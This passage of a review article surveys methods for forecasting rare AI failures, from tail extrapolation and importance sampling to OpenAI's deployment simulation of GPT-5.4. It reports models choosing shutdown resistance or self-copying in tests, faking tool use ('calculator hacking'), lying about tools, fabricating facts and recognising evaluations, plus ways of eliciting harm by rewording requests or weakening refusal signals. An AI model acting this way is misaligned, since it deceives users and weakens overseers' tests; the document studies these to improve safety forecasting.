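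A forecast that is too low can make a developer overconfident. The tail line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. They also compared the tail line's forecasts with a "no change" baseline, the highest elicitation probability already seen in the test. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for the baseline, which gives a skill score of 0.64. When the worst query's probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger sample, the line had predicted the crossing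 75% of the time. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, judging this hit rate also requires the rate of false alarms.

In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger held-out sample from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not compare any forecast with live use, although OpenAI later did so with its predicted rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The experiments were backtests, and they extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues say that generating billions of queries to check a forecast would cost too much, and they expect the line to extend to that scale with only a little more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as any they tested.

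### Misaligned actions and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. They had the same model write a test of 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere, each with one misaligned option and one acceptable one. In this test they varied the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before users' messages, using about 100,000 prompts that Claude wrote for different jobs and personalities. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

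The average absolute error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. These averages include many easy cases in which some prompt in the small test had already pushed the probability above 50%. Developers need a forecast more when no test prompt has done so, and in those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, which lowers the skill score from nearly 0.6 to about 0.2. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged the probability over ten questions, which is a better measure of a general tendency than a single question.

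Another experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive one write fewer. Jones and colleagues fitted the tail line to a few hundred attacks from each of two Claude models and predicted which model would find the worse query for the same money. They were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic's summary reports only the 79%. The 54% baseline covers all the comparisons, so it doesn't show how much skill the 79% reflects.

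### Real users' prompts

Language models wrote all the queries in these experiments, following a few templates. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts people had written, taken from the toxic part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the worst-case forecast was too low for all of them.

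In one example, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to predict the worst of 2,050 prompts, about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example because its error was large, but it shows that forecasts can fail even at scales far below deployment.

They trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which makes the forecast too high on average because the usual rule for placing those scores on the graph treats the highest as less rare than it typically is. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of query that the test misses, which makes the forecast too low. If one query in 50,000 uses an unusual and effective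 trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten million will include about 200. The test queries without the trick may contain no information about how the model responds to it, in which case no formula can correct the forecast using them alone.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret, with rare prompts designed to extract it. Their training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

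A danger of this approach is that a forecast also becomes more accurate if the model gets worse in a predictable way. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, and with a fixed split of the prompts, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

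### Changing users, attackers and graders

A test that was representative before release can stop being so if users' behaviour changes. Jones and colleagues did not study this, but they suggest building tests from past conversations or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. Updating should help with gradual changes. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. When they drew the password test only from the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

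Attackers are harder to allow for because they can revise a request after each refusal, searching for the worst query rather than drawing one at random. Angell and colleagues show how much the wording can matter. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite. In a check by direct sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites.

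Jones and colleagues limit their claims about misuse to attackers who do not adapt. A developer can also search for dangerous prompts directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that this may turn up failures too rare for any user to ever trigger, or miss common ones by trying the wrong prompts.

A grader also has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and its mistakes become important when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a query whose true elicitation probability is one in a million will be measured at about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times too high. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in most experiments by using one fixed sentence as the target, which misses every other wording. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the grader and acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the grader fails to recognise.

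### Small probabilities for known queries

A developer uses the tail line to predict how a model will behave on queries nobody has seen. Fitting the line requires the elicitation probability of each test query, and estimating these by sampling takes a lot of compute. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 produces, on average, one harmful answer in every 10,000.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse, and sample answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

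estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version]

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.02%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones.

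Real weights vary widely. If the unsafe version writes very differently from the original, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimate. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 questions.

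Direct sampling used 10,000 answers per query, so the comparison can confirm estimates only down to about one in 10,000, but some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of a closed model don't have.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) also uses an unsafe version of the model but extrapolates from it. Its method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the original and unsafe models' scores for each possible next token. Pernice and Aranguri measure how often various mixtures comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. If mixtures with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, respectively, the forecast for the original is 0.01%.

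Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to identify which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. It did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measured only whether the method ranked the requests correctly, so estimates that were all ten times too high would have received the same score. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew from the unsafe model without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri found the straight-line trend by experiment and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

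### Random inputs from a known source

Another version of the problem is to estimate how often a random input will produce a rare output when the tester knows exactly how the inputs are generated. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in very small models that always choose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. They built eight artificial sources of text and looked for output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

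Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token. The other two don't need to find such an input. The better of these splits the model's final internal state into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across samples, turning 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the parts may be uncorrelated but still dependent, which can bias the estimate.

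Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits a safety test. Both kinds of importance sampling scored better than both alternatives. The researchers settled the details using four sources of text, then tested on four others and found the same ranking. That makes the comparison more convincing, but it covers only single tokens in models with at most four layers, not harmful answers several paragraphs long.

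Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for inputs that trigger harmful responses, because a model could respond harmfully only to inputs that are practically impossible to find, such as a secret code. Importance sampling would then report a probability of zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores another sampling method, which moves step by step towards unusual outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of children's stories, so the method's value for safety testing is still unknown.

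Angell and colleagues also tried to predict risk on unseen queries. They randomly split 7,725 rewritten requests, estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of them, and used these estimates to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. If a share *F* of the test queries has an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if one test query in 1,000 is above the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above it.

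They report that these predictions were reliable, but the test was easy. The random split put different wordings of the same request in both groups, and the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller. The formula also assigns no chance to exceeding the highest probability in the test, so predicting the worst of a billion queries would still require a tail line. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the method of Jones and colleagues, which would replace the fixed sentences with actual rates of harmful answers.

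## Misbehaviour rates predicted before release: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecast

A developer can estimate how often a model will make an error that appears once in a few thousand answers by counting the errors in tests, provided the test messages resemble the ones users will send. OpenAI takes its test messages from users' past conversations with an older model. In March 2026 it used this method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Williams and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the model's behaviour in live use.

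### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample conversation openings.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and removes the rest.
2. **Generate new answers.** The unreleased model answers the last message, under conditions as close to the live service as the team can make them.
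3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Record the forecast.** The team fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each answer. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated answers as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. **Check it.** After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations.

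The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The conversations and the graders

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data, so only the three later models have forecasts. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are backtests.

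Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, graphic violence and encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background.

The sample includes only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and other companies' software. The forecasts and the outcomes have the same exclusions, so comparing them is fair, but the rates may not hold outside the sample.

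OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and reported the results, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. The graders were also OpenAI models (GPT-5 Thinking). A grader that misses half of all lies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate. A good score therefore shows that the simulation predicts the grader's labels, which is useful only if the labels are right. For the deception categories, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, but it would miss deception that a future model left out of that reasoning.

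### When the team fixed the forecasts

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, along with the categories, scoring rule and statistical tests. Williams and colleagues say this was before the release, but their measurement window, days 7 to 21 after deployment, ran from 12 to 26 March, which implies a release on 5 March. A time zone difference might explain the discrepancy. Either way, the forecasts were on file before the window opened.

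On 20 April the team filed new forecasts because it had since made the simulation more realistic. It kept the same categories, window, scoring rule and tests. The outcomes existed by then, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The April forecasts are therefore outcome-blinded, and only the March ones are fully preregistered.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found a programming error and a copying error in its baselines. Because of the copying error, the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better by comparison, and OpenAI disclosed and corrected them.

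### The tests against two baselines

The first baseline, "no change", assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports it in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. For each category, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their misbehaviour rates in live use, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The test covers only nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

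The registered measure is the logarithmic score, averaged over turns and then over categories. Because most turns are harmless, the differences are tiny, so the table gives them in hundred-thousandths. Negative values favour the simulation. The win counts come from the OpenAI-hosted version of the paper by Williams and colleagues.

| Forecasts | Baseline | Categories won | Mean difference | *p* |
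|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, preregistered | No change | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcome-blinded | No change | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes | No change | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The *p* values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, the difference in each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, 512 for nine categories, and counts how many combinations favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does. In the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts, 24 combinations did, so *p* = 24/512, or about 0.047.

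The simulation predicted no better than a baseline of "no change". The April forecasts had seemed slightly better than that baseline only because of the copying error. Recalculating the score for fabricated facts with the right baseline changes the mean from −7.8 to +3.2.

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, and the final *p* value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones filed before the measurement window, did not reach significance against either baseline.

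Challenging Prompts was also easy to beat. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt in the test, so the fitted line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, close to GPT-5.2's 13.3. The published scores imply that a forecast of "no change" would have beaten Challenging Prompts by 5.8 units on the same nine categories, almost as much as the 6.1 by which the simulation beat it. The simulation's lead is therefore weak evidence that the simulation predicts live rates well, but good evidence that Challenging Prompts predicts them badly, which OpenAI had reason to want to know.

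### Calculator hacking and the other large errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To see how much this cost, compare each forecast *p* with a perfect one. If the observed rate is *q*, the extra logarithmic penalty for small rates is close to

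*q* log(*q*/*p*) − (*q* − *p*)

With *q* = 0.000352 and *p* = 0.000017, the penalty is 0.00073. Averaged over 20 categories, it adds 0.000037 to the mean, slightly more than the 0.000032 by which the simulation lost to "no change". This one miss may explain the loss, but the comparison doesn't establish that it was the only cause.

But the "no change" baseline was also wrong about calculator hacking, predicting 11.0, about a third of the true rate. The penalty for this error adds 0.8 to the baseline's mean, so the category's net effect is 2.9. Without this category, the simulation would still have been 0.4 behind over the remaining 19, which is close to a tie.

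Other categories had effects as large or larger. Forecasts and outcomes are per 100,000 turns, and the last column shows how much each category adds to the mean difference, again in hundred-thousandths:

| Category | Simulation | No change | Outcome | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +5.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +2.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +0.7 |
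| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −0.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −4.9 |
| The other 15 together | – | – | – | +0.1 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%, while a forecast of "no change" would have been less than a third of the actual rate. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancels this gain. The simulation would have beaten "no change" on average if the team had left out fabricated facts, and would have clearly lost if they had left out lying about tools. The result depends too heavily on two or three categories to show whether the method has skill.

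Some of the error on fabricated facts may come from the measurement. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives in this category (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

The logarithmic score also gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. The simulation's forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5, but the error hardly affected the mean because there were only 4.6 cases per 100,000 turns. A company that worries more about extremism than about needless questions would need to weight the categories by severity, and to choose the weights before seeing the results.

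### How close the rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates, across 60 pairs of category and release.

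Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because "no change" does almost as well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for either method, and correlations of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". The correlations are high mainly because some categories are a hundred times more common than others, and these differences persist from one model to the next.

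The simulation's advantage varied a great deal between releases. The table shows the typical error factor (the geometric mean) for the nine content categories whose rates Williams and colleagues publish for every release:

| Release | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (backtest) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (backtest) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (outcome-blinded) | 1.5 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.1 differed most from its predecessor, and the simulation was much better there. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that rates would fall in all nine categories, but they rose in three, including sexual content, where the rate went up by two thirds. Simulating a release seems most useful when the new model behaves very differently from the old one. OpenAI makes a similar argument from the GPT-5.4 data, where the simulation was more accurate than predicting no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates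 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

### The 92% figure

OpenAI's most prominent result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. There were 27 cases in all, from nine content categories over three releases, but these figures cover only the 13 in which the live rate turned out to change by a factor of at least 1.5.

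The filter is sensible because predicting the direction of a change as small as 11.3 to 11.4 is close to guessing. But nobody can apply it before release, because it depends on the outcome. A developer who reads a forecast of "up" doesn't know whether it belongs to the 13 cases or the other 14. Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

A developer could instead filter on the size of the predicted change. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. This success rate is a fairer guide to how far to trust a forecast of a large change, and it is still a good result for a small sample.

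The comparison with Challenging Prompts is less clear. The two methods disagreed in 8 of the 27 cases, and the simulation was right in 6 of them. It would get at least that many right by luck about one time in seven. Three of those 6 cases were for extremism, where every model passed all the challenging prompts, so the test predicted no direction and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The ties still show a weakness in Challenging Prompts, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change.

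Most of these cases are also backtests. On GPT-5.4, the only release with outcome-blinded forecasts, both methods got 7 of 9 directions right. Four of the nine met the filter, and of those the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. A forum post presenting the work of Williams and colleagues nevertheless attributes the 92% to "our GPT-5.4 study", though it mentions the filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the filter in the article but not in its key points.

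### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start different conversations after the release, or because the simulated conditions differ from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own live conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Because this run used the right conversations, any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the simulated conditions. Any difference between the two simulations came from the change in conversations. ECMWF isolated an error in much the same way when it reran its failed forecast for Europe with only the tropical East Pacific corrected.

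The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated the simulated answers with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next.

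Changes in the conversations over time still matter. The GPT-5.2 conversation openings dated from 11 December to 31 January, so the newest came 40 days before the period they were used to predict. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. They now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

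Developers can also cancel a bias that affects both models equally. For harassment, the simulation gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. The live rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Applying the 3% fall to GPT-5.2's live rate gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the true rate than 36.5. Adjusting all nine content categories this way would have lowered the typical error for GPT-5.4 from 1.5 to 1.4. This is only a small backtest, but the adjustment takes almost no extra work because developers already know the old model's live rate.

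### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Forecasts of misbehaviour will also be too low if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would with real users. Tests based on old conversations should reduce this error, since real people wrote them for their own reasons.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. In the other two, a monitor searched the model's reasoning either for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test or for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the model's work.

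| Measure | Live use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is undergoing an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. Some users also set ChatGPT small tests or ask for help with schoolwork, which probably explains most of the 5% in live use.

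The top figure of 26.8% mostly reflects one of the 15 scheming tests it pools. That test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied more than half the samples and nearly all the cases where the model mentioned an alignment test. The model never mentioned one on eight of the other tests, but most of those had only about 300 samples each, far too few to detect the rate seen in live use.

The simulation's rates are close to those in live use, but lower on all three measures. A reply under the forum post suggests that models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less in a simulation without simulated tools. If so, the simulation has slightly too few of these events, and could also miss misbehaviour that tool failures provoke. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, whereas a real forecast uses an older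 model's. Even so, the simulation is far closer to live use than any of the traditional tests. It was also used to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would mention a test. The forecast was 2.7 times per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 2.2, while a forecast of no change would have been 10.3.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

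OpenAI's answer is to have a second model invent what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated call gets the same result
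- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which harmless commands can really run
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real ending and the simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

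That result shows that the endings look plausible to a GPT-5.4 judge, after eight rounds in which the team improved both the simulator and the judge. It doesn't show that the misbehaviour rates are right. The team checked the rates more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the simulated rates matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error. This is easier than a forecast because the same model tends to repeat its earlier calls. When a new model makes different calls, the simulator can draw less on the original conversation.

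### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders cannaccess ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered the last message in 100,000 of these conversations.

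The forecasts missed live rates by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent data. They picked the better of two models 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These results are weaker, but an outsider has fewer baselines to compare them with, because predicting "no change" requires live rates that only the developer knows.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases the prediction was within a factor of 11 of the live rate. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its live rate, even though the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote them. But the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. WildChat contains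 little work of that kind, because two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error on the deception categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors about concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat messages to rank 15 models from four companies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary faults, such as overconfident answers, and that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. No other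 company has published misbehaviour rates from live use that could be used to check such a ranking, so it remains untested as a forecast.

### New and very rare failures

Williams and colleagues also forecast that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's turns. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 20 cases on average, and the team assumed that its audit would always detect a kind with ten or more. As predicted, the audit found no new kinds of misalignment.

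This is weak evidence that the audit works. The only new misalignment the team knows of in these releases is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The team reports that the audit would have found it before release, but the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran that test. Someone who always predicted "nothing new" would have been right for two of the three releases.

OpenAI says its method can't reliably measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Forecasting it would require one of the estimators for rarer failures, such as a tail line or importance sampling.

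### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but by July 2026 it had not scored another set. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, gives expected rates of disallowed content and says the method is "still experimental" and sometimes has significant biases. It also reports that in a simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways.

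In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. The forecasts compare one simulation with another, which cancels any bias the two share. The card predicts about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer bad answers on mental health, and no other significant change. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories would seem to change by chance. The simulation had also improved, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations.

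The same card was the natural place to score the GPT-5.5 forecasts, but OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation so much that the new live rates were no longer comparable with the old estimates. In April, for example, OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 to produce about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns. In July it expected 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, while predicting no significant change between the two models. Most of the drop must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measures harassment.

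A developer can improve its method and still score the old forecasts if it keeps the old graders and runs them again on a sample of live conversations. OpenAI wrote that it would prioritise making such checks possible for future cards. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. To test that prediction, the company would have to count the same flags in its employees' real work with both models.

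## Rules and proposals for publishing forecasts and having them checked

OpenAI chose which misbehaviour rates to forecast for GPT-5.4, labelled the outcomes with its own models and decided when to publish the comparison. An outside body could choose the questions and score the predictions instead. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes a procedure for this called a prediction evaluation.

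In a prediction evaluation, a developer sees the results of one set of tests on a model and predicts the results of a second set without running them. A judge then grades the prediction. Chan reasons that a developer who can't predict the results of a few more tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in use, where conditions vary much more.

### The regulator example

Chan imagines a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release certain high-risk models. The regulator would proceed as follows:

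1. The developer submits the model with its own test results, and the regulator builds a second set of tests of the same kind but with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, it asks the developer whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
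5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model does.

If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve. The developer may run the new tests itself, but then somebody has to check that it doesn't adjust the results to match its predictions.

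The second set has to differ enough from the first to test understanding. If the first set measured help with some chemical weapons, the second could cover others, or give the model tools such as web search. The regulator can also limit the developer's time or computing power, or describe only some of the tests. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

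A developer could pass Chan's proposed prediction evaluation and still be wrong about how its model will behave in real use. Predicting behaviour after release requires knowing which situations will arise as well as how the model will respond, and the proposal addresses only the response. When OpenAI traced the errors in its GPT-5.4 forecast, it found that changes in users' conversations were a separate source of error, which a prediction evaluation would miss.

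### What counts as a good prediction

For yes-or-no questions, chance (50%) is a fair baseline only if the model succeeds on about half the tests. If it succeeds on 150 out of 200, a developer who always answers "yes" gets 75% right. Similarly, Finley could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado.

Chan also suggests a better standard, a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Suppose this group gets 78% of the 200 answers right and the developer gets 82%. The developer's skill score is 0.64 against coin-flipping but only 0.18 against the control group. The developer got eight more answers right than the control group, a difference that could easily be luck.

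The direction of an error matters too. Underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more. Chan points out that this gives developers a strong incentive to overestimate. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the Brier score. Suppose the regulator multiplies the penalty by *k* whenever the model turns out to have the capability. A developer who believes the probability is *q* then expects the smallest penalty by stating

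*p* = *kq* ÷ (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

With *k* = 4, a developer who believes the probability is 20% does best by reporting 50%. If the regulator punishes only underestimates, the best answer is always 100%, and the forecasts contain no information.

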